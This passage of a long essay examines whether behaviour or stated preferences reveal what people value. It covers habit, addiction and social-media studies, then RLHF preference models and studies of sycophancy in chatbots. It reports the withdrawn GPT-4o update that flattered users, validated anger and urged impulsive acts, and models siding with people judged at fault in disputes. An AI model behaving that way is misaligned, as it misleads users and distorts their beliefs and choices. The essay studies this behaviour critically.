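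Since 65% and 76% add up to 141%, at least 41% of the behaviours were both prompted by habit and intended. At most 24% could have been habits that didn't match what the person intended. So habits usually seem to match intentions, and a system that learned from habitual behaviour would often be right about what people intend. But people can intend to do something without valuing it. The woman may intend to open the feed every night and still think that she spends too much time on it.

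People may also be poor judges of how habitual their behaviour is. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) studied how 809 adults responded to a chance to help, and how 112 American students drank coffee in everyday life. Habit strength predicted what people did as well as or better than inner states such as mood, but people tended to overlook habit when explaining their behaviour. Neal and colleagues found something similar before their popcorn experiments, when 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good. If the woman says she opens the feed because she enjoys it, she may be giving the most natural-sounding reason for something she does every night.

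### Wanting without liking

People sometimes have a strong urge for something that gives them little pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory of why this happens. They distinguish liking, the pleasure a drug or another reward gives, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. In their theory, brain systems that use dopamine produce the "wanting" but not the pleasure. Drugs make these systems more sensitive for a long time in some vulnerable people, who then "want" the drug more and more without liking it any better.

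*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that ordinary wanting has a goal that a person can state, such as passing an exam. "Wanting" in quotation marks is an urge triggered by cues for a reward. Its strength depends on what the person has learned to associate with the cue and on the current state of her dopamine systems. A smoker who has sincerely decided to quit may therefore feel a strong urge to smoke when a friend lights up, even though she still intends to quit.

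"Wanting" also differs from a habit like the professor's walk to the closed door. He follows a fixed routine and drops it when it fails. Someone with a craving may cross a city at night, borrow money and find a new dealer, none of which is routine. Such resourcefulness usually suggests that a person cares about her goal, so a machine that learned to discount only automatic behaviour would treat her effort as evidence of how much she values the drug.

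The woman's evenings could involve either, or both. She may reach for the phone out of habit, feel an urge to open a red notification, and then find the videos dull, but her record would look the same if she had enjoyed them.

### When the habit is rational

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, economists at the University of Chicago, gave a different account in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They argued that past consumption changes how much a person values present consumption. A rational person considers this when she chooses, including how consuming today will affect her later, so her choices reveal her preferences even if she is addicted.

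For example, suppose an evening has the following value to the woman, depending on what she has been doing lately.

| What she has been doing | Feed tonight | Novel tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6 | 5 |
| Watching the feed | 4 | 1 |

Watching the feed makes every later evening worse, including evenings with the feed. Becker and Murphy call this tolerance. It worsens evenings with the novel even more, so the feed's advantage grows from 1 to 3. They call this reinforcement. For simplicity, we assume that one evening moves her from one row to the other, and γ is again the factor by which she discounts each day's wait.

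If she has been reading, switching to the feed gains her 1 tonight but loses her 1 on every later evening, so it is worth doing only if 1 > γ/(1 − γ), or γ < 0.5. If she has been watching, going back to the novel loses her 3 tonight but gains her 1 on every later evening, so it is worth doing only if γ/(1 − γ) > 3, or γ > 0.75. With γ at 0.6, she would stick with whichever she had been doing. A week of flu, when she was too tired to read, could turn her into a watcher permanently, and she would be right to stay one given how much she discounts the future.

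No sensible person discounts tomorrow that steeply. But if the novel stayed this unrewarding for a year after she gave up the feed, she could rationally keep using the feed even if she discounted next year's evenings by only a third. She could also truthfully say she wished she had never started using it. On this account, her remark that she would rather read is partly a wish that her past had been different, and it doesn't show that she is making a mistake tonight.

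One test of whether a person is like this or is acting on cues is whether they consume less of something when it gets worse. Becker and Murphy's addict would eat less popcorn if it was stale, and which hand she used should make little difference to how much the taste mattered to her. A defender of their model could say that popcorn is worth more in a cinema because it goes with films, but that doesn't explain why using the other hand would make people fussier about freshness.

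How people respond to news about the future can also help show whether they are acting from habit. If a government announces that cigarettes will cost more next year, a rational addict smokes less now, because smoking now will make her want more when they are expensive. Someone responding only to cues would smoke as much as before. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) found signs of such foresight in American cigarette sales. But Gruber and Kőszegi (2001) showed that a smoker who foresees the future but gives too much weight to the present would also cut back early. Cutting back early is therefore evidence against a purely cue-driven habit, but it doesn't show that a smoker's choices match her own long-term plans.

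Whether a person wants to restrain her own future choices distinguishes these last two more clearly. Becker and Murphy's addict doesn't want a lock on her phone, because she expects to do tonight exactly what she now thinks best. A person who wants the lock must expect to do something other than what she now thinks best.

### Paying people to put the phone down

Social media experiments have produced evidence of this kind. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group of the 61% who asked for less than $102 to do it. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew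 less about the news, and their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations on an index.

Several weeks after the payments ended, people who had deactivated Facebook still reported using the app about a fifth less than the control group. They also asked for less money to stay off for another month than they would have without the break. An economist who used only their initial demands would have valued Facebook more highly than they did after a month without it.

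These results fit a cue habit that weakened with disuse, but they also fit Becker and Murphy's model. In the example above, the woman would read for one evening if she were paid more than 3, and after that she would prefer to keep reading. The well-being figures come from people who knew they had given up Facebook, and the experiment left out those who valued it most.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 Americans who used Android phones. The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This persistence is evidence of habit, and it could help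 determine the size of the habit term, which observation alone could not.

Other participants received a tool for limiting their own future screen time and were not paid to use it. It reduced their use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Becker and Murphy's addict would have ignored the tool. People also underestimated their future use of the apps and seemed to pay little attention to how present use would affect it. The three economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model, but if it is roughly right, people would still choose to spend most of that time on the apps even with perfect self-control, so a designer who treated all the woman's viewing as a lapse would probably overcorrect.

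Choices can also differ from what people would like for reasons other than habit or weak will. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with real money on more than 1,000 American college students. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to leave Instagram, if other students stayed on. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. A student who is the only one to leave TikTok misses what her friends are talking about, which wouldn't happen if they all left. She makes no mistake by staying on, and her choice correctly reveals what she prefers given what others do. But it doesn't show whether she is glad that the platform exists, because she has no option to remove it for everyone.

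### Habits that outlast their reasons

Mill's claim works well as a prediction. Someone who knew the popcorn eaters' habits could have predicted more accurately how much they would eat in the cinema than someone who knew only that the popcorn was stale. Those habits would have been a worse guide in the meeting room, much as Mill thought a man's conduct in private life was a poor guide to how he would behave as a monarch.

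But the people who ate stale popcorn in the cinema differ from Mill's domestic tyrant, who habitually cares about power and enjoys exercising it. They got little enjoyment from the popcorn, and presumably formed the habit by eating better popcorn. So Mill's phrase "habitual feelings and thoughts" covers more than a record of behaviour can show. To know a popcorn eater's practical interest in Mill's sense, an observer would have to know how he felt about the popcorn as well as how often he ate it.

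Mill recognised the difference himself. In *Utilitarianism*, also published in 1861, he says that the will grows out of desire but can become independent of it, so that a person keeps doing from habit what he once did from desire. Mill wanted people to be virtuous from habit, since others can rely on a man whose good conduct doesn't depend on his mood. But he added that the result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good".

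## What systems learn from clicks, ratings and surveys

The popcorn researchers could ask people how much they liked what they had just eaten. Companies that run feeds and chatbots can ask users too, but they rely heavily on evidence that is easier to collect. Every visit produces a record of behaviour, such as clicks and time spent. Some users also give an immediate judgement by pressing thumbs-up or picking the better of two answers. Later judgements, such as survey replies or messages regretting some advice, are harder to get because most people have moved on by then.

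If the woman watches her feed for an hour on Thursday and likes a video, a system that learned from her viewing time or her like would show her more videos, but one that learned from her complaint on Sunday would show her fewer.

### Why more watching can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people could regret the time they spend on a feed even if the company running it cared only about their welfare and not about selling advertising. The reason they give is that the company would still judge its users' welfare by how long they stayed.

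Kleinberg and colleagues model a viewer whose impulsive self and reflective self share control. The impulsive self reacts first to each video. If the video appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the viewer goes straight on to the next one without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The researchers call p the moreishness of the content, after the way people eat one potato chip after another.

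While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value of v from each video. After each one, there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every video also costs her W, the value of whatever else she would have been doing. On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos before the reflective self has had enough. She then has to keep watching until a video fails to appeal to the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and she loses W on each. The expected length of a visit, T, and its expected net value to her, S, are therefore

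T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self foresees all this and opens the feed only if S is zero or more. The table shows what happens if v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Videos per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will put up with | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
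| Easy to leave, but interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If a company changed its feed and visits grew from five videos to ten, the change could have doubled the value of her visits or reduced it to nothing, and the company could not tell which from the length of the visits. If the company then made the feed even slightly more moreish than in the fourth row, she would stop opening it altogether. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly collapse.

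A good feed may still have some moreishness, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, and q stays at 0.8. Her gain from a visit is then highest, at 6.5, when p is about 0.55 and she watches about six videos. Removing all the moreishness would reduce her gain to 5. But a company that maximised the length of her visits would raise p to about 0.9, and she would watch between fourteen and fifteen videos and gain nothing.

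The model counts only the reflective self's preferences as the person's own. Kleinberg and colleagues state this assumption openly, but it is normative, and Armstrong and Mindermann thought observation could not supply assumptions of that kind. If the woman's last few videos on a Thursday give her a rest she needs, the model wrongly counts them as a loss. It also assumes that she can predict how a visit will go, but people in the screen-time experiment underestimated how much they would use their apps. A real user might therefore keep coming back to a feed that leaves her worse off, and the company would never see the collapse in visits that should have warned it.

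### What Twitter users said they wanted

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

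The tweets Twitter chose were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the most recent tweets, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. They made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier.

People wanted the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they wanted the ranking's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. So engagement was a fair guide to what people said they wanted overall, but it was misleading about politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed their dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

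Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if not and 0 if indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. This feed could therefore leave users hearing less from people they disagree with, even though it followed their stated preferences.

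Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the attacks on opponents without showing people more from their own side. But this adds the designer's own preference about what a feed should contain. Readers' stated preferences do not justify that addition, though the effect of hostility on other people may well do so.

These simulations were exploratory and drew on only about twenty tweets per person. If few of those were civil tweets from the other side, readers had little chance to ask for more of them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats. They answered straight after reading each tweet, so the study compares behaviour with immediate judgement and does not show which feed they would have been glad of a month later.

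### How a comparison becomes a reward

Chatbots learn more directly from people's judgements. In RLHF, developers use raters' comparisons between pairs of responses to train a preference model, which gives each response a number r. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

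This is the noisy-choice formula with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the numbers to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that get high numbers, usually with a penalty for writing too differently from how it wrote before.

If 70% of raters prefer A, then r(A) exceeds r(B) by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90% prefer it, the gap is 2.20. The gap depends on how reliably raters pick A, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. For example, 90% of raters might prefer an answer with a tidier layout, while only 60% prefer an answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction, because the rest do not notice that the other answer lacks the warning. The gap would be 2.20 for the layout and 0.41 for the warning.

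Flattery can distort the numbers the way habit distorted the estimate of how much the woman valued her feed. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but one praises the rater, which adds 1 to the log-odds that she picks it. Raters will then pick it about 73% of the time. The preference model learns only from their choices, so it will give the flattering answer a number 1 higher, just as it would if the answer were more useful.

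A comparison is a stated preference that the rater usually forms on the spot, and she will not have to live with the answer she picks. If both answers are drafts of a message to a user's estranged brother, she can judge which reads better but not how the brother would take it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference datasets capture such short-term preferences, so training on them may not serve people's long-term interests. They add that developers now often use other training data too, such as examples generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role.

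Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that a comparison also does not record why the rater chose as she did, how strongly she felt, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public. A developer could ask her for all three, but the standard method does not use them.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too ready to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

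For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said the ratings were often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user might give it to an answer that solved her problem or to one that told her she was right.

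*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released the model because its A/B tests were favourable, even though some testers had felt that the model was slightly off. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. Such tests can catch many faults, but they were poorly suited to catching excessive agreeableness, because the people judging the new version were the same people whose approval had made it too agreeable.

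In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is the company's own diagnosis of a single release, so it does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. Experiments in which people talk to models with different instructions are better evidence of whether people prefer flattery.

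### Whether people prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes one case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

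Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o in an eight-round chat. They randomly assigned each person to a version that treated the person's actions as justified or one that treated them as unjustified. Afterwards, people who had used the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

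The comparison exaggerates how much people like flattery, because the other version was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may simply have disliked being condemned, and they might have rated a model that asked questions and gave a balanced opinion as highly as the flattering one. The critical version may also have made people more contrite, which would explain some of the difference in apologies.

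It is also unclear how many of the participants should have apologised. In two related experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where the Reddit forum's community had judged the writer to be at fault. In the live study, people brought their own quarrels, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some participants were presumably in the right. But both versions of the AI had only the participant's account, so its agreement was not a good reason for anyone to become more certain.

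The ratings are weaker evidence of what people wanted than they seem, because many participants did not realise that the model was flattering them. They called the flattering version objective or fair about as often as other participants said this of the critical version. A person who gives high marks to advice she thinks is impartial may want impartial advice and be mistaken about whether she got it. To learn what she prefers, a developer would have to tell her that the model agreed with everyone in her situation and then ask her to rate it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might shift once people can see the flattery, but their experiments did not test this.

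### Ratings now and regret later

The participants in these experiments gave their ratings as soon as the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of what happened afterwards, using conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for any that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions that did not fit their values.

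Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers found signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations in the sample. Many people in this last group had sent messages Claude had written to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to. Some came back to say they regretted it at once, that "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

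The researchers also compared these patterns with user ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The share was well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, but above average when someone had apparently adopted a false belief.

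| What the classifiers found in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against her values | Well below average |

The low ratings in the last row are partly a result of the method, because the classifiers looked for regret, among other signs, and someone who has just written that she regrets sending a message is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The other two rows are more informative. They suggest that a system trained on these ratings would learn to do more of what sometimes leads to regret, and that people's later judgement would not always correct this. For example, most of the people who had come to believe in conspiracies against them still believed in them, and so saw nothing to regret.

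This evidence has several weaknesses. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. The sample includes only users who chose to give a rating. The researchers could see regret only if a person expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed most of it. They also acknowledge that people may want to defer to someone else on some matters. If a man has a chatbot write his messages because he is bad at writing them, and he is happy with the results, he has not obviously acted against his values.

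Sharma and colleagues also tested an alternative to training directly on users' ratings, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. The size of the set had little effect on how likely the chosen answer was to take over the user's judgement. So this preference model did not share the bias in users' ratings, but using it did not correct the chatbot's existing tendency.

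### Why people's answers can mislead

Later judgements avoid some of these problems, but surveys that ask people what they want have others. For example, people often have to imagine a situation they are not in. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery increased how right people felt by about two points when they imagined someone else's quarrel, but by only one point when they discussed their own. It reduced their willingness to make amends by 1.34 points in the imagined case and 0.49 in the real one. The imagined cases also used a single prepared reply instead of a conversation, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer who had run only the study with imagined quarrels would have expected a much larger effect.

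Answers also depend on how a question is framed. The students who priced a coffee mug asked for about twice as much if they thought of themselves as selling it. Similarly, the woman might say yes in a survey if asked whether she wanted help to spend less time on her phone, and no if asked whether the app should hide videos she enjoys, even though the same setting could do both.

People also give answers that make them look good. If the woman says she would rather read, she may be describing the kind of person she would like to be. An anonymous survey would help if she were trying to impress the researcher, but not if she were trying to think well of herself.

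What people want also depends on the situation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. Of those who mentioned whether the AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Many added conditions, such as that it should sound human only if someone asked it to.

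The researchers' conclusion that comparisons between two answers cannot capture such conditions is too strong, because a preference model normally scores an answer together with its prompt. If raters prefer a plain answer to most prompts and a chatty one when the user has asked for company, the model can learn the difference. It cannot learn a difference that does not appear in the prompt, such as whether the user has just come home from a funeral. It also cannot satisfy two people who type the same words but want opposite things if it scores each answer the same for both. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly acknowledges that one default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week.

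The instructions are fairly shallow evidence. They averaged 40 words and came from a survey of about twenty questions that people typically finished in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind" preferences. The question also invited people to say how the AI should behave in different contexts, which probably led more of them to include conditions. Human coders agreed only moderately on which values an answer mentioned (kappa 0.49). Still, many people asked for the truth, while other people, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, gave higher marks to a model that told them what they wanted to hear. The two groups may have wanted the same thing, because it is easier to ask for honesty in general than to notice when a reply that takes your side lacks it.

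### When behaviour is the better evidence

Behaviour can correct a stated preference when the person has tried the options and can easily stop. Suppose a man tells a streaming service that he likes documentaries. Over a year he deliberately picks a dozen, gives up on each after ten minutes, and watches detective series to the end. His answer was a guess, and he has since found out what documentaries are like. The service should probably recommend another detective series, unless it starts each episode automatically. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, viewing time is a good guide to value in just this kind of case, where p is 0 and nothing draws the viewer into watching more.

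Some actions also take more thought than others. People decide to follow an account on Twitter or to press a button that says "do not recommend", but they can linger over an angry tweet without deciding to. Milli and colleagues mention a proposal to judge recommendations by whether people come back to the site, instead of by how long they stay. This would work well in the two-selves model, because the reflective self decides whether to open the feed. It would work less well for someone who opens it from habit. The people who were paid to give up Facebook for a month valued it less afterwards, so users may keep returning to a site partly because they haven't spent time away from it.

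The woman's assistant could let her choose on Sunday what it will offer her on Thursday evening, with a button to switch if she changes her mind. It could then ask her on Friday whether she was glad about what she did. If she picked the novel, switched to the feed and was pleased on Friday, she would probably start picking the feed on Sundays too, and the assistant would have little left to work out. But she might pick the novel every Sunday, switch every Thursday and be sorry every Friday. To act on her Sunday choices and Friday answers, the assistant would then have to remove the button, or at least make it harder to press, and she might object to that on Thursday.

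## What a person would want if fully informed

The woman's answer on Friday is better informed than her choice on Thursday, because by Friday she knows how the evening turned out. Many philosophers have held that a person's good is what she would want if she knew everything that bears on a choice. On that view, her viewing record and her remark about reading are evidence of what a better informed version of her would want, but neither settles what is good for her. Philosophers who hold this view have to explain how that version differs from the woman herself.

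### From Mill's judges to a perfect forecast

Mill gives an early version of the idea in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He proposes deciding which of two pleasures is more desirable by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, it is the more desirable one. If they would also accept more discontent to have it, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, Mill ranks it as higher in quality. Where they disagree, he goes by the majority.

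Many people who once enjoyed poetry give it up for drink, which seems to count against Mill's ranking. He answers that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasure because they had no time or opportunity to exercise it. He doubts that anyone who could still enjoy both ever calmly chose the lower. A competent judge therefore has to remember both pleasures and still be capable of them. To avoid the emptiness that Macaulay complained of, Mill would need evidence of the loss besides the drinking, such as a drinker being bored by poems he used to love even when he is sober and rested.

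Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces a long line of later theories to Mill's test. He takes its root idea to be that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being, whatever else is true of it. On this reading, her preference makes the option better for her. Mill's words also allow a weaker reading, in which the judges only report which pleasure is better, as people who have climbed two hills can report which is higher.

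Mill's judges are other people, who decide by vote, but later writers mostly consulted an improved version of the person herself. In a passage of *The Methods of Ethics* that Sobel quotes, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick considers defining a person's good by her desires. He says the definition would have to refer to what she would desire if she thought she could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. The condition that she thinks she could get it matters for people who have adjusted to narrow options. The clerk who stopped reading the notices for senior posts might want such a post if she believed the firm would consider her.

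The American philosopher Richard Brandt described a process that a person could at least begin, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that the patient draws on the science of his day, publicly available evidence and logic. He then repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could affect a particular desire. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Brandt calls a desire irrational if it cannot survive this treatment. Nobody tells the patient what he ought to want. If a smoker goes over the facts about lung disease a hundred times and still wants to smoke, his desire is not irrational by Brandt's definition.

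The economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their behavior even when they make mistakes, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. Economists who try to remove errors from choices are looking for something like true preferences.

All these theories have the same general form:

X is good for A if and only if A, idealised in way C, would want X.

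The answer depends heavily on what C requires. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Suppose the woman comes home tired, wrongly thinks she left her novel at her sister's, and is halfway through a murder mystery.

| What C requires | What changes for her | What she might then want tonight |
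|---|---|---|
| No false beliefs | She learns that the novel is in her bag | The feed, if she would have chosen it anyway |
| Going over the known facts vividly and often | She keeps picturing how tired she will be tomorrow | The novel |
| A perfect forecast of each evening | She feels in advance how restful the feed would be and how hard it would be to follow the plot | The feed |
| Knowledge of everything | She knows who the murderer is | Neither |

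### Asking what the informed self would want for the actual one

The last row is absurd, since a woman who doesn't know who the murderer is could still enjoy finding out. The theory goes wrong because it changes the person whose good it was meant to identify. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy, which is explaining a feature of something by what would happen under certain conditions when those conditions would change the feature. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Peter Railton's theory of a person's good as an attempt to avoid this fallacy.

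Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ found himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. A+ has no desire for more information, because he already has all of it, but he might well want more if he were about to become A again. Similarly, the woman's informed self would not read the mystery but could want the actual woman to read it, and to reach the last chapter without knowing the ending.

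Railton's main example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear drinks and how quickly they would help. If he were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear drinks, or at least to act as if he did. Railton concludes that clear drinks are good for Lonnie and milk is not.

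Railton says the drinks are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his dehydration, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. Those facts also explain why an imaginary person would recommend the drinks, but the recommendation isn't what makes them good for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might give a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth, but the laws of physics, not the physicist's opinion, explain why the probability is one fifth.

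Lonnie can also come to want the right drink without an adviser. He gives in and drinks the milk, then feels worse. Later he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it is familiar, and feels better the next morning. After several trips like this he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never learn why they help. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. It gives a reason to expect some match between people's habits and their good, and he predicts from it that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do.

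He also calls the mechanism unreliable. It works less well the more indirect the link between an act and its results, and Railton thinks people often live out a normal life without noticing some of their most basic interests. It would work poorly in a case like the woman's evenings, because each video pleases her within seconds, while the tiredness comes the following afternoon, when a dull meeting could equally explain it. A system that learns from habits therefore has better reason to trust them when their results come quickly and have an obvious cause. Even then, habits can mislead, since the habitual cinema-goers could taste at once that their popcorn was stale and seem to have kept eating it.

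### The adviser and the tyrant

Mill's domestic tyrant enjoys domineering and takes no pleasure in his family's affection, though Mill thinks he would be happier if he were the kind of man who did. Under Railton's test, we consider what the tyrant's fully informed self would want him to seek. That self would have to compare three outcomes. The numbers below are invented and represent how strongly the informed self would prefer each outcome if he were about to live it as the tyrant.

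| Outcome | Strength of preference |
|---|---|
| The tyrant goes on domineering | 4 |
| He tries to change and fails, so he gives up domineering but gets nothing from affection | 2 |
| He tries to change, succeeds, and lives lovingly with his family | 9 |

If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the adviser should want the tyrant to try when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 4,

which means p > 2/7, or about 29%. If we hold the tyrant's character fixed, p is 0 and the adviser tells him to carry on. At even odds the attempt is worth 5.5 and the adviser tells him to change. Mill says only that it is "probably too late", which could put p on either side of the line.

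Railton includes Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that determine Lonnie's good, so the tyrant's ability to change should count as well, even though Railton's phrase about A's "actual condition" may seem to treat the tyrant's character as fixed. Whether a habit is in the tyrant's interest can then change over his life. He might have had a good chance of learning to enjoy affection at twenty and almost none at sixty, so the same habit could be against his interest at first and in his interest later. It could also depend on what help he can get.

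The calculation assumes that the adviser prefers the loving life. If full knowledge leaves him as fond of power as the tyrant is, he might give that life only a 3, and then no chance of success would justify the attempt. Under Railton's definition, which life he would prefer depends on the man's psychology.

Mill's own test does not rely on the tyrant's tastes, because a competent judge must be able to enjoy both pleasures and the tyrant cannot. His kinder neighbour qualifies only if he too has enjoyed ruling a household by fear, and there may be few people who have known both pleasures and can still enjoy both. If such judges preferred affection, their verdict would rank it above ruling by fear, but would not show whether the tyrant could ever enjoy it.

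Railton accepts that if the tyrant really cannot change, the theory may count something repulsive as part of the tyrant's good. He thinks it better to call cruel ends morally bad than to insist that they could never benefit anyone, and he warns against wishful thinking about human nature. This is a reasonable way to separate what benefits a person from what is morally good, but it means that an adviser who cared only about the tyrant's good would help him dominate his family.

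### Lives that no single person could compare

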